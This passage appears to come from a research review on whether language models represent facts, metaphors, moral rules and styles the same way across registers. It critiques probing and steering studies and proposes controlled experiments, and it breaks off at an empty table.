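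The benchmark results suggest that at least some factual knowledge does not depend on the features. Compared with random removals, removing the features reduced accuracy at choosing the right ending for an English story by 9.1 percentage points in Gemma and 6.4 in Llama. The corresponding changes on elementary science questions were a gain of 2.6 points in Gemma and a loss of 0.3 in Llama. But the science questions do not retell the stories, so they do not show whether a story's content survives the removal. To find out, the researchers could write the same events as a story and as a police report, remove the features and check whether a probe can still identify what happened in each.

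### Metaphors and their literal paraphrases

Metaphors allow a more direct comparison, because a literal paraphrase can express much of the same meaning. In *The Geometry of Metaphor*, Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026) built 130 sets of short sentences such as "The breeze is ice" and "The breeze is cold". A second dataset uses adjectives both literally and metaphorically, as in "The skin is dry" and "The wit is dry". They tested models from four families with 7 to 72 billion parameters. In each prompt, they gave four labelled examples and asked whether a new sentence was literal or metaphoric.

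At the full stop of the new sentence, the two main directions of variation in Llama-3.1-8B's activations more or less separated the two kinds. The researchers then added the difference between the two kinds' mean activations to the model's activations and measured how far its answers moved towards those it gave for the other kind, where 0 means no movement and 1 means the gap closed completely.

The direction from the noun metaphors also worked on the adjectives. It scored 0.23 towards "literal" and 0.67 towards "metaphoric", at least as high as the adjectives' own direction (0.23 and 0.47). The adjective direction worked less well on the nouns, scoring 0.14 and 0.25. In Mistral-7B, it scored only 0.02 and 0.15 on the nouns, so the strength of the shared direction varies between models.

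These directions come from prompts that ask for a label, so they may represent the word "metaphoric" that the model is about to print. Li and colleagues therefore also steered the models while they explained what an adjective meant. The explanations changed too, so the directions affect more than the label. For "icy pavement", Llama's explanation changed from "extremely cold and slippery" to "extremely cold and unfriendly". Across seven models, difference-of-means steering made 26 to 52 percent of literal explanations metaphorical, but only 3 to 28 percent of metaphorical explanations literal.

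Li and colleagues argue that the models have a general concept of metaphor. They trained small sets of directions on adjectives from eight domains, such as temperature and taste, and directions trained on all eight worked better than directions trained on one. Some of the advantage came from having more data, but with less data the combined directions still did as well or better in six of the eight domains in Gemma-2-9B. However, the combined training data included the domain being tested, so the result does not show transfer to a new kind of metaphor.

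Tuomi reached the opposite conclusion by testing four adjectives in Phi-2 (cold, sharp, bright and heavy), each in a literal and a metaphorical context, such as a bucket of ice and a party with a cold reception. The difference between the two contexts gave a separate direction for each word. The directions for "cold" and "heavy", which both describe moods, had a cosine similarity of 0.58, but the direction for "bright" had similarities of only 0.03 to 0.14 with the other three. Pushing Phi-2 strongly along the literal direction for "cold" on a passage about a sharp tone made it continue with "below zero". A general direction for literal meaning should have led to something about physical sharpness instead.

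The two studies measure different things. Li and colleagues prompt for the same judgement about every sentence, which could lead a model to represent all metaphors similarly. Tuomi prompts only for a continuation, and the contexts differ in topic as well as figurativeness, so each direction probably reflects topic to a large extent. The six similarities between Tuomi's directions average 0.24, so the directions could still share a component. Four words in one small model are also too few to rule out a general direction.

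A direction that distinguishes metaphors from literal sentences does not show whether the two share their content. Li and colleagues' other task is more relevant because models judged whether a paraphrase suited a metaphor. They were right in 70 to 86 percent of cases, so they can often connect a metaphor with its meaning. A truth probe could be used to test whether this connection also affects truth scores. After the sentence "It is minus ten outside", both "The breeze is ice" and "The breeze is fire" are literally false, but the first conveys something true. If a frozen probe consistently scored the first higher than the second, and did not do so in a control without the weather report, its scores would reflect what the speaker means.

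## Does a rule keep the same representation as a maxim, a statute and a story?

A rule is harder to follow across registers than a fact. "Metformin lowers blood glucose" is true or false, but "Do not read other people's letters" tells people what to do and also gives them a standard for judging what others have done. A direction that researchers call a rule representation could therefore stand for three different things:

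- The rule as a statement is what the text forbids or requires. A historian can describe the rules of a Victorian household without being bound by them.
- The rule as an instruction in force affects what the model does. An assistant under orders not to read other people's letters should refuse to summarise a folder of them.
- The verdict is a judgement on a case, such as "It was wrong of Ben to open his sister's letter." A model could reach it through this rule, through another rule about privacy, or through a general sense that Ben did something bad.

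A model can represent the statement without following the instruction, and it can give the right verdict without having seen the rule.

### One rule in four registers

| Version | Text | What the reader has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Maxim | Do not read other people's letters. | Whether there are exceptions |
| Statute | Whoever reads a letter addressed to another person, without consent or lawful authority, commits an offence. | That the penalty implies a prohibition |
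| Casual advice | honestly just don't read other people's letters, you'll only upset yourself | Whether reading them is wrong or only unwise |
| Fable | A magpie read the letters she carried for the other birds. When the owl found out, no bird ever gave her another. | The rule itself |

These versions differ in content as well as register. The statute allows exceptions, and the casual advice appeals to the reader's own interest. The fable states no rule, so a reader could just as well conclude that messengers should be discreet or that lost trust does not return. This is a different problem from truth in fiction, because the magpie's story can teach the rule even though its events never happened.

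People do not always agree on what a fable teaches. *MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025) is a multiple-choice test built from 709 fables and short stories. Two annotators checked each item, and in 152 cases the moral or one of the wrong options had to be replaced. When the question took a different form, the best of the 2025 models tested contradicted their own choice of moral in roughly 20 percent of cases. A probe may therefore fail on fables because the model has not worked out the rule.

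### Rules versus consequences

Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, looked for a direction that separates rule-based from consequence-based questions about moral cases. The cases came from ETHICS, Moral Stories and Social Chemistry 101, three collections of everyday situations. Shi added questions from templates, and a typical rule question was "Given the social rule that [norm], is this action acceptable?" The consequence version was "Considering the outcomes and effects on those involved, is this action acceptable?"

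The training set had 180 texts for each of the four combinations of question type and correct answer ("acceptable" or "unacceptable"). For each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Shi trained one logistic-regression probe for question type and another for the correct answer, both on the activation at the last token. In Qwen2.5-7B, the question-type probe's scores had a correlation of 0.90 with question type and 0.03 with the correct answer. The answer probe's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the correct answer and 0.02 with question type.

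Shi concludes that the two directions are orthogonal because the two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.03. But question type and correct answer are uncorrelated in the texts by design, so any two probes that detect them well will have nearly uncorrelated scores, whatever the angle between their directions.

Both probes were perfectly accurate on 240 more questions from the same collections. The answer probe's score is a little suspicious, because Qwen itself answered only 61 percent of those questions correctly. The probe may have relied on cues to the label that have little to do with the model's judgement. Shi acknowledges that question type is partly predictable from the collection a case came from.

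### Could words such as "must" and "duty" explain the result?

The templates make this likely, since nearly every rule question mentions a rule and many include "should". To check, Shi wrote 32 questions with new phrasing and compared the question-type probe with three methods that use only words:

| Method | Accuracy on template questions | Accuracy on new phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies of single words | 100% | 50.0% |
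| Frequencies of word pairs | 100% | 43.8% |
| Probe on activations | 100% | 59.4% |
| Hand-written keyword list | 87.9% | 75.0% |

The probe beat the stronger word-frequency method, which uses single words, by 0.094, or three of the 32 questions. Shi reports this lead as 0.156, which is the probe's lead over the weaker method. The probe got 19 questions right, and guessing would do at least that well about one time in five. The keyword list got 24 right, so words are enough to explain what the probe detected.

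Shi also tested the probe on each of four groups of cases after training it on the other three. It was at least 90 percent accurate on three of the groups and 52 percent accurate on the last, in which both types of question open with the same words. However, the published examples from that group ask whether an excuse justifies setting aside "the applicable moral rule" or makes an action acceptable "despite the general prohibition". Neither asks about consequences, so faulty labels may explain the low accuracy.

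On neutral prompts, the direction did not predict whether a model would reason from rules or from consequences (a correlation of −0.06). Adding the direction to the activations did change the models' answers, but the results are inconsistent. For rule questions whose correct answer is "acceptable", the same addition at the same layer of Qwen raised the score for "acceptable" by 2.03 in one set of results and lowered it by 1.08 in another.

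Duty words affect what models say about obligations. In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) asked models whether sentences about everyday situations were "deontic", meaning that they express a duty. GPT-4o classified 2 percent of the original sentences as deontic, and 98 percent after the researchers added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to". Adding negated forms such as "must not" also produced a rate of 98 percent. These words affect people too, but less strongly. On a scale from 0 to 5, they raised the average rating of obligation from 1.9 to 3.3 for people and from 0.1 to 4.9 for GPT-4o.

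The result partly reflects a correct reading of the question, since a sentence with "must" usually does express a duty, even a silly one, and "must not" expresses a duty to refrain. Still, it suggests that a probe trained on maxims and statutes might learn to detect words like "must", and such a probe would not detect the rule in the magpie's story.

Shi cautiously describes the direction as sensitivity to how a question is posed. The direction doesn't represent any particular rule, and the study did not vary register.

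### Moral content or the word "morally"

In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) controlled for cue words more strictly. They wrote pairs of phrases such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground". Other pairs differed in prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence, and some only described good and bad things. Five people who did not know the intended categories rated the pairs, and 227 of 242 passed. The researchers showed each phrase to 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters, once followed by "is morally" and once by "is".

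The first test used sparse-autoencoder features that an earlier search had picked out as moral. With "morally" in the prompt, these features were at least 70 percent as active on descriptive phrases, such as one about a harvest after steady rain, as on moral ones. Without the word, their activity on moral phrases fell to between 1 and 33 percent of its previous level, so they were mostly detecting the word. But the autoencoders captured little of the difference between the two phrases in a pair, so the models may well represent moral content that these features miss.

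The attention heads that most affected the models' moral verdicts did not depend on the word "morally" in this way. They were about as important for judging manners or prudence as for judging morality, with a ratio of 1.00 when the prompt included the word and 0.90 when it did not. In prompts without the word, they were also as important for phrases in which something good or bad happens to a person and nobody's conduct is at issue, such as winning or losing a raffle.

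This makes verdicts a poor test of whether a rule keeps its representation. A verdict direction could transfer from the maxim to the fable just because reading the letters is bad in one and the magpie comes to a bad end in the other, and it would transfer equally well to a fable about theft. The models did have information about which standard applied. When they were asked, their answers matched the annotators' choice for 81 to 92 percent of the prompts, but the standard identifies only the kind of rule.

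### Does vocabulary select the features?

Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, examined which of the model's neurons were active on 54 moral prompts, using Transluce, a tool that lists active neurons with AI-written descriptions of what each responds to. They counted a neuron as ethics-related if its description contained words such as "moral" or "harm". About 5 percent of the listed neurons qualified, whether the prompts were classic dilemmas, role plays or versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can sacrifice one person to save five. Many of the most prominent descriptions instead matched the prompt's setting, such as railways, medicine or law.

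Dasdan and colleagues suggest that a prompt's surface vocabulary determines which family of features dominates, and that the model forms its answer within that frame. If so, the statute about letters might activate legal features and the fable might activate animal features, and the model would handle the same rule differently in each. They call it a "vocabulary trap" when incidental wording changes the verdict, or the reasons for it, even though the morally relevant content stays the same.

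Their best evidence comes from 31 trolley prompts. Some changed the mechanism, for example from a lever to a hypnotic trigger, and others changed who the people were. Changing the mechanism reordered the eight highest-ranked neurons somewhat more, with an average distance from the original prompt of 262, compared with 233 for changing the people. They did not test whether this difference was significant. Some of the reordering is probably noise, because two prompts that differed only in spacing shared only six of their ten highest-ranked neurons.

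The researchers list four other explanations:

- Neurons whose descriptions contain a prompt's words may rank highly without selecting any frame.
- Legal or medical features may be a legitimate part of reasoning about a legal or medical case.
- The model may just compare five lives with one, which would explain why it often recommends intervening whatever the mechanism.
- Training may have made the model cautious about choosing between named groups, which would explain its hesitation when the people's identities changed.

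Moral vocabulary alone does not put ethics-related neurons near the top of the ranking. The trolley prompts contain almost no moral terms, yet their highest-ranked ethics-related neuron had a median rank of 3. In a prompt that asked the model to rank moral foundations, the highest such neuron ranked 78th. Dasdan and colleagues suspect that concrete harm to identifiable people matters more than vocabulary. But the tool scores the prompt and response together, so the moral language missing from the trolley prompts could have come from the model's answers.

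The audit is exploratory, as its title indicates. It covers one model and one response per prompt, and the researchers did not intervene on any neuron. The trolley prompts vary the situation but never present the same situation in a different register. The researchers propose matched paraphrases, repeated responses and interventions on the candidate features as next steps.

### Sentences, short stories and fables

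*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compares text types closer to the ones in question here: declarative sentences from ETHICS, short narratives from Moral Stories, and fables. For each collection, Reblitz-Richardson took the difference of means between texts with moral content and morally neutral ones. In one example pair, a dog snaps greedily at its reflection and loses its bone, while in the neutral version it trots home with the bone.

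The directions were therefore refitted for each collection. In OLMo-3-7B, the cosine similarity with the direction fitted to the pooled data was 0.53 for the fables and 0.36 for the declarative sentences. Reblitz-Richardson treats the three directions as distinct. We would need repeated estimates from the same collection to tell how much of the difference is noise. The pooled data also includes some of the texts used to fit the directions it is compared with.

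The paper also reports an AUROC of about 1.0 for transfer between collections, apparently for a trained probe rather than for these three directions. As with the truth probes of Ying and colleagues, low cosine similarity does not rule out good transfer. The moral direction was equally accurate on original and paraphrased fables, at 96.7 percent, but the paraphrases were still fables, so this test does not show whether the direction carries over to other forms, such as maxims or statutes.

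The collections differ in topic, length and source as well as text type, and the fables do not restate rules from the declarative sentences. The high transfer score suggests that a model can detect moral content in all three kinds of text, but these contrasts cannot show whether it represents the same rule in the same way in each.

### An experiment with 320 texts

A direct test would start with 40 rules. Writers would express each rule and its opposite in four registers (maxim, statute, casual advice and fable), for a total of 40 × 2 × 4 = 320 texts. The opposite of "Do not read other people's letters" could be "You may read other people's letters", and in the matching fable a magpie could read them without anyone minding.

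Half of the rules should be prohibitions and half requirements, so that "not" appears both in the rules ("must not") and in their opposites ("need not"). If a rule and its opposite differed by only one word, that word would reveal which was which, as *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) points out about moral sentence pairs. Its 200 pairs share at least 60 percent of their content words but differ in several words, and meeting both conditions took about five rounds of rewriting. The difference in length within a pair also needs a limit. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) allowed the longer sentence to be at most 1.5 times the length of the shorter one.

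The 40 rules would form 20 pairs of near neighbours that share vocabulary, such as "Do not read other people's letters" and "Do not delay other people's letters". A representation that captured only the topic of letters could not distinguish these two rules.

The fables need an extra control because of the raffle result. In half of them, someone should break the rule and suffer for it, and in the other half someone should keep it and prosper. Otherwise, a probe could use the unhappy ending. Readers who do not know the labels should then choose what each text expresses from four options: the rule, its neighbour and their opposites. Liga and colleagues kept a pair only if at least four of their five raters agreed with the intended answer, which would be a reasonable standard here too.

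A probe would test whether one direction separates rules from their opposites. The researcher would train it on 30 rules and their opposites in three registers (180 texts), then freeze it and test it on the other 10 rules and their opposites in the fourth register. Neighbouring rules would go together into either the training set or the test set. Repeating this for every combination of held-out register and held-out group of 10 rules would test every text once.

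Passing would still only show that the model has a general direction for "this is binding". A matching test would check for the particular rule. For rule i in register r, the researcher would compute

d(i, r) = a(rule i in r) − a(opposite of rule i in r)

where a is the activation. Both texts are in the same register and on the same topic, so most of what comes from register and topic cancels. The maxim's difference for reading letters should then be more similar to the fable's difference for reading letters than to the fable's difference for delaying them. Guessing would get 20 of the 40 comparisons right on average.

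The researcher would run both tests again with word counts in place of activations. The other usual controls apply as well.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The frozen probe stays within a preset margin of a refitted one in every unseen register, rules match themselves better than their neighbours, and word counts do clearly worse | Supports invariance |
| The frozen probe fails in one register but a refitted probe works there, and training on more varied registers does not help | Refutes invariance for that register |
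| The frozen probe works, but rules match their neighbours just as well | The direction stands for obligation in general |
| Word counts do as well as the activations | Vocabulary may explain the result |
| Refitted probes fail on fables and the model cannot pick the right moral | No test of invariance, because the model has not understood the rule |

These tests concern the rule as a statement. To study the rule in force, the researcher could give the model each text as an instruction, add a request that would break the rule, and compare how often the model follows the rule. To study verdicts, the researcher could follow each version with the same case about Ben and his sister's letter. These results might differ from those of the earlier tests. For example, a model could represent the statute and the magpie fable in the same way but reasonably obey only the statute, because the fable isn't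 written as an order.

With 40 rules, the experiment could refute invariance more easily than support it. Each register would have 40 rules and 40 opposites, so an AUROC of 0.8 would have a 95 percent confidence interval of about ±0.10. That is precise enough to detect a large drop on fables, but showing that the loss is smaller than 0.05 would require about 200 rules, much as with the medical facts.

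## Can steering move content and style separately?

A steering vector separates content from style if adding it changes one and leaves the other alone. Experiments published in 2026 found that a vector for content can also carry over the wording or layout of the texts it came from, and that a vector for style can change what the model claims. The content experiments used simple relations between words and varied the format and language. The style experiments used literary voices and individual authors, which are closer to register.

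### Function vectors and concept vectors

A model that reads "hot → cold, big → small, clean →" will usually answer "dirty", because it infers the relation from the examples. In 2024, Eric Todd and colleagues described function vectors, each of which encodes a task of this kind. Adding the function vector for opposites while a model reads "fast:" makes it answer "slow", even though the prompt contains no examples.

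Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, asked whether such a vector represents only the relation or also the format of the examples. They used seven relations: opposites, synonyms, categories, causes and effects, translations, past tenses and plurals. Each relation appeared in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple choice in English. They ran 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, 1,050 in all, through Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 and 72 billion).

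One study compared function vectors with a new kind, concept vectors. Each type of vector is the sum of the outputs of a few attention heads. Each layer has dozens of these heads working in parallel, and each head adds its own vector to the residual stream.

For function vectors, the researchers chose heads by their causal effect. They replaced the inputs in the examples ("house → cold, eagle → small, clean →"), which destroys the relation, and then swapped one head's output for its average output on intact prompts. The head's score is

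effect(head) = P(correct answer | broken prompt with the swap) − P(correct answer | broken prompt)

averaged over prompts, relations and formats. A high score means that this one head can restore part of the lost answer.

For concept vectors, they chose heads by similarity across formats. They computed the cosine similarity S_ij between a head's outputs for every pair of prompts. They set D_ij to 1 if the two prompts illustrated the same relation, in whatever format, and to 0 otherwise. The score is

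invariance(head) = ρ(S, D)

where ρ is the rank correlation over all the pairs. It is high if the head's outputs for "opposite" resemble one another in English, French and multiple choice, and differ from its outputs for "plural".

### Do the two methods find the same heads?

In Llama-3.1-70B, the function vectors grouped by question type, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90 within a type. Two function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular if one came from open questions and the other from multiple choice. The concept vectors grouped by relation, although a weaker grouping by question type remained, with an average similarity of 0.55. This contrast is not strong evidence by itself, because the researchers had picked the concept heads for this property.

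The two methods mostly picked different heads. The last column of the table gives the overlap between two random lists of 100, which is 100² divided by the number of heads in the model:

| Model | Heads in the model | Shared among the top 20 | Shared among the top 100 | Expected by chance among the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 1 | 28 | 9.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5,120 | 0 | 6 | 2.0 |
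| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 4 | 39 | 12.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5,120 | 1 | 13 | 2.0 |

Opiełka and colleagues conclude that separate mechanisms carry the abstract relation and produce the answer. The highest-ranked heads fit this conclusion, but further down the two rankings the overlap is about three to seven times that expected by chance. Part of the excess arises because both kinds of head lie in similar layers, but the rankings are probably related as well.

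In another check, the researchers inserted head outputs from prompts in one format into prompts in another, for example from open questions into multiple choice. The same function-vector heads had the largest effect, and the concept-vector heads still had no clear effect. So the heads that contribute most to the answer can help across formats, even though their outputs depend heavily on the format.

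### The "salty" example

To compare how well the vectors steer the models, the researchers wrote prompts that mix two relations. A prompt might give three pairs of opposites, then two English-to-French translations, and then a new word. The models tend to continue with the second relation, and the researchers tried to steer them back to the first.

For the word "salty", Llama-3.1-70B gave a probability of 49 percent to "sa", the start of the French *salé*, and 2 percent to "sweet". The table shows what rose most after the researchers added a vector for opposites, in percentage points:

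| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open questions in French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice in English | an opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" begin *sucré* and *doux*, two French words for "sweet", so the French function vector encoded both the relation and the language. The vector from multiple-choice prompts mostly encoded the layout, in which every answer starts with a bracket. Vectors from Spanish prompts raised the probability of French words almost as much as vectors from French prompts did, so the language component seems to represent something like "answer in a foreign language". This component was negligible in the two smaller models.

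Function vectors generally had the larger effect when they came from the same format as the new prompt. Concept vectors had smaller but steadier effects when the formats differed. They did almost nothing if the prompt contained no examples of the relation, so they can strengthen a relation the model has already picked up but cannot introduce one. The effect sizes are hard to compare directly because the researchers tuned the steering strength and the number of heads for each model and did not hold side effects equal.

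Opiełka and colleagues suggest two explanations. The concept heads might detect the relation and the function heads carry it out, or the concept heads might belong to a backup mechanism that normally has little influence. Their earlier paper, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025), shows that a model can detect a relation and still answer incorrectly. They gave Llama models 300 open questions, and the concept vectors still grouped by relation on the 132 questions that the model got wrong.

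The earlier study also found relations without a stable vector. The researchers tested "previous" and "next" on familiar lists (Tuesday → Monday) and on made-up rows where the answer is the letter or word just before or after a star. The vectors grouped by the kind of list, or by whether the items were words or letters, and there was no common vector for "previous". By contrast, the vectors for opposites and categories had an average similarity of about 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open questions and multiple choice. A search for format-independent heads can therefore fail, which makes its successes more informative.

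None of these prompts varied register, and lists of word pairs leave little room for it. But a vector for accuracy that is built from textbook prose, and chosen for its strong effect on that prose, may also produce textbook wording, just as the French vector produced French words.

### Style vectors from matched pairs

Researchers usually keep content out of a style vector by subtracting the representations of two texts with the same meaning. *StyliTruth* (Shen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used about 4,000 questions, each with an ordinary answer and one in the style of Shakespeare, and about 4,100 Chinese questions, each with an ordinary answer and one in the style of the eighteenth-century novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*. For each attention head, the style vector is the difference between the mean activations for the stylised and ordinary answers. If both answers contain the same claims and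 the additive model holds, the content cancels out.

Matching content is harder for individual authors, because they tend to write about their own topics. Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, studied abstracts of computer science papers. For each of an author's real abstracts, the researchers had the model write a neutral abstract from an outline of the same paper, then subtracted the neutral abstract's activations from the real one's. On their validation data, 36 percent of the abstracts generated with the resulting vector were attributed to the right author, compared with 34 percent for a vector that contrasts the author with other authors.

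Subtraction removes only what the two texts share. In each pair, a person wrote one abstract and a model wrote the other, so the vector also contains whatever distinguishes human prose from the model's.

### When a new style makes answers less truthful

Shen and colleagues steered models towards the two literary styles and put questions to them from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was correct and whether it was helpful, with instructions to ignore its style. A separate style score, from 0 to 1, multiplies three measures: how often a classifier recognises the style, how similar the meaning is to that of an unstyled answer, and how fluent the text is. These are results for Qwen1.5-14B-Chat:

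| Method | Style score (novel) | Truthful and informative (novel) | Truthful and informative (Shakespeare) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No style or truth directions | 0.004 | 68% | – |
| Difference of means | 0.100 | 29% | 14% |
| DRESS, an earlier method for style steering | 0.105 | 31% | 33% |
| StyliTruth | 0.155 | 50% | 39% |

The first row comes from a test of how many directions to use. With zero directions, the method should leave the model unchanged, so the row probably describes the unsteered model. If so, style steering reduced good answers by more than half, and the proposed repair recovered about half of the loss.

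To explain this, they trained two probes on each attention head, one for style and one for truth, and listed the heads where each probe was most accurate. In the heads on both lists, the style difference and the truth difference were more closely aligned, positively or negatively, than in other heads (p = 0.01, with a medium to large effect). The style difference in one head and the truth difference in another were almost perpendicular. Steering a shared head towards Shakespearean style would then also move its activation along the truth direction.

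Some of this alignment may come from the truth pairs. Shen and colleagues assume that the true and false answers to a question differ only in truth. But if true answers to trick questions tend to be more cautious, the truth difference also includes some tone, just as a confounded truth direction includes formality.

### The repair

In the shared heads, StyliTruth finds the K main directions of the style differences, V_s, and projects them out of the truth differences ΔA_t:

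ΔÃ_t = ΔA_t (I − V_s V_sᵀ)

This is a form of linear erasure. The method takes the main directions of what remains as the truth directions, which are perpendicular to the style directions. While the model writes, the method adds both sets of directions, steering more strongly on tokens whose activations are further from those of stylised or truthful answers.

The projection also removes some of the truth signal. Shen and colleagues estimate the lost share as K/d, where d is the number of dimensions, and call it negligible. But they work on single heads, which have 128 dimensions in this model, and their preferred K is 64, so the formula gives a loss of about half. The formula also assumes that the style and truth directions are unrelated, but the method is needed because they are related in these heads.

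Results for other settings suggest how much the separation contributes. Without it, the share of truthful and informative answers fell from 50 to 32 percent. With K = 128, the style directions fill the whole head and leave no truth direction in the shared heads, but the share was still 42 percent. Leaving truth steering out of the shared heads therefore worked better than applying it there without separation, which supports the claim that style and truth steering interfere. However, more than half of the improvement over DRESS remained without any truth direction in those heads. Using the same strength for every token reduced the share to 20 percent, a larger loss than from removing the separation.

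The loss may also reflect general disruption more than a specific effect on truth. When asked whether Apple computers can get viruses, one steered model gave an answer in the novel's style that amounts to "Why bother about that?" This counts against informativeness, but it doesn't express a false belief about computers. The comparison lacks the usual control for general disruption, which is a random push with the same side effects.

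The test set also looks small, since every truthfulness figure in the main comparison is a multiple of 1/72, which suggests 72 questions. StyliTruth's advantage over DRESS would then be 14 answers for the novel and only 4 for Shakespeare. The direction of the effect is fairly consistent, as StyliTruth also beat DRESS in all six comparisons on three smaller models, by 1 to 14 percentage points. The repair is still far from complete. One answer the paper presents as a success states, in mock-Shakespearean English, that medieval scholars generally believed the Earth was flat, which is itself a common misconception.

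The style vectors came from matched pairs of answers with the same content, but adding them still changed how often the models answered truthfully. Measures of similarity in meaning can miss this damage. DRESS answers in Shakespeare's style had an average similarity of 0.82 to the originals, but only a third of the same model's answers to TruthfulQA were both truthful and informative.

### Several aspects of one author's style

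An author's style has many parts, so one vector may summarize it poorly. In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026) had a model rewrite a sample of an author's text to reverse one aspect at a time, such as tone, syntax or figurative language. They then subtracted the average activation of the rewrites from that of the original to get a direction for that aspect.

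Some aspects are hard to change alone. GPT-4.1 rated how much each of six aspects had changed in 200 rewrites per target. The intended aspect changed most in the following shares of cases:

| Aspect | Changed most |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 98.5% |
| Tone | 93.5% |
| Syntax | 87.0% |
| Perspective | 63.5% |
| Figurative language | 50.5% |
| Structure | 25.5% |

A rewriter can swap a word without changing the rest of a sentence, but changing the structure or point of view tends to change tone, grammar and vocabulary too. Rewriting a claim as a story or a fable would have the same problem.

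In Llama-3.2-3B, all the aspect directions shared a large component. With that component removed, 60 percent of the pairs pointed away from each other. Tran and colleagues describe this as a shared "authorship backbone" with conflicting remainders. The conflict is partly a result of the subtraction. If the common component is close to the average of the vectors, the remainders add up to nearly zero, and vectors that add up to zero must point away from each other on average.

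A steering test gives better evidence that the remainders matter. Steering with the common component alone produced a style score of 0.267 from a model that compares writing styles. Adding the combined remainders at 1.5 times their normal strength raised the score to 0.359, and subtracting them at normal strength lowered it to 0.153. Steering with the remainders alone failed. In a separate comparison, the figurative-language direction scored 0.463 by itself and a combination of four aspects scored 0.485, so a single aspect was enough for most of the effect.

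The backbone may reflect the difference between human and model writing instead of anything about the author. Every aspect direction subtracts model-written text from human-written text, so this difference would appear in all of them. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the backbone could partly reflect the rewriting model.

Stronger steering also made it harder to change style without losing meaning. The style score rose until the steering strength reached about 0.5, after which similarity to the source text fell sharply. The best strength varied by text, and choosing it separately for each one gave a high style score (0.48) with a similarity of 0.69.

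Researchers can also look for style directions without choosing the styles in advance. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *Sampling Reveals Style*, sampled 30 answers to the same prompt and took the two directions along which the activations varied most. In Qwen3.5-4B, 73 percent of these directions matched a style control that people had asked for, such as formality or sarcasm. In DeepSeek-7B-Chat, only 35 percent did, because the main directions mixed style with the structure of the text. Style was therefore not the largest source of variation in that model's answers, but a direction for style alone could still exist among those along which the activations varied less.

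### Perpendicular vectors with equal style accuracy

Popp and colleagues compared their subtraction vectors with vectors from a second method. They trained a small network to read three abstracts by an author and predict a vector that makes Qwen3-4B write more like the author's real abstracts. At layers 18 to 20, the two kinds of vector had average cosine similarities of −0.03 to −0.05, so they were almost exactly perpendicular. They worked about equally well:

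| Method | Attributed to the right author (203 known authors) | Attributed to the right author (328 new authors) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.0% | 22.9% |
| Vector from subtraction | 34.5% | 26.2% |
| Predicted vector | 35.0% | 28.4% |
| Author's real abstract | 53.2% | 41.5% |

A little algebra shows how this is possible. For a small push v, the change in any measure of the output is approximately

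change = g · v

where g contains the sensitivity of the measure to each coordinate of the activation. Suppose g = (1, 1). The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, and each changes the measure by 1. So does (0.5, 0.5), with a shorter push. A successful vector only has to point partly along g, and in a space with thousands of dimensions a great many unrelated vectors do.

Finding a vector that makes text sound formal does not show that it is the only style direction. Another dataset or method could give a perpendicular vector that works as well. Removing the first vector may therefore not remove formality, and a content direction perpendicular to the first may overlap with the second. Style vectors from two experiments can also have low similarity and still affect style in the same way. The same is true of content vectors.

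The experiment supports a weaker claim, because both effects are small. Among the known authors, one steering method gained 7 abstracts and the other gained 8. The classifier also relies on topic, which is why it does well without steering. The predicted vectors acted on all 36 layers and the subtraction vectors on only three, although the prediction method reached 34.0 percent when restricted to the same three layers. Popp and colleagues did not test whether the vectors are specific to each author. Both kinds of vector might push every abstract away from the model's usual prose and towards human writing in general.

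### The best probe and the best steering vector

A researcher who wants a content direction often trains a probe and then steers with it. Sadeghi and Becker, who found that their best truth probes made relatively weak steering vectors, tested a whole range of directions between a probe and the difference of means:

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

The direction behaves like the Fisher discriminant when λ is small and approaches the difference of means as λ grows. The experiments tested 13 values of λ, plus the difference of means itself, for truthfulness and sentiment in three models.

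Probing worked best when λ was close to the average variance within a class, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. With the difference of means, AUROCs fell to between 0.60 and 0.89. Steering worked best when λ was 10 to 316 times as large as the best value for probing. The best λ was larger for steering than for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

For example, suppose the mean representations of true and false texts differ by (1, 1), and the variance within each class is 1 in the first coordinate and 0.1 in the second. A Fisher discriminant probe then points along (1, 10), giving more weight to the second coordinate because it varies less within each class. If the later layers respond only to the first coordinate, steering along the probe has about a seventh of the effect of an equally long step along (1, 1).

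A good truth probe trained on mixed registers puts less weight on the coordinates that register affects. The direction that best separates true from false statements across registers may therefore be a poor choice for changing the model's answers.

For sentiment, the first results were less clear-cut, because the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means and a direction in between did better than both. But the probe and the steering experiment had used different texts. The probe read the first 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt consisted of the first 24 words followed by "Overall, the experience was". Sadeghi and Becker repeated the experiment with the steering prompt in both roles. The table gives the effect of the best direction, relative to the difference of means, on reviews that they had not used to choose it:

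| Model | Different texts | Same text |
|---|---|---|
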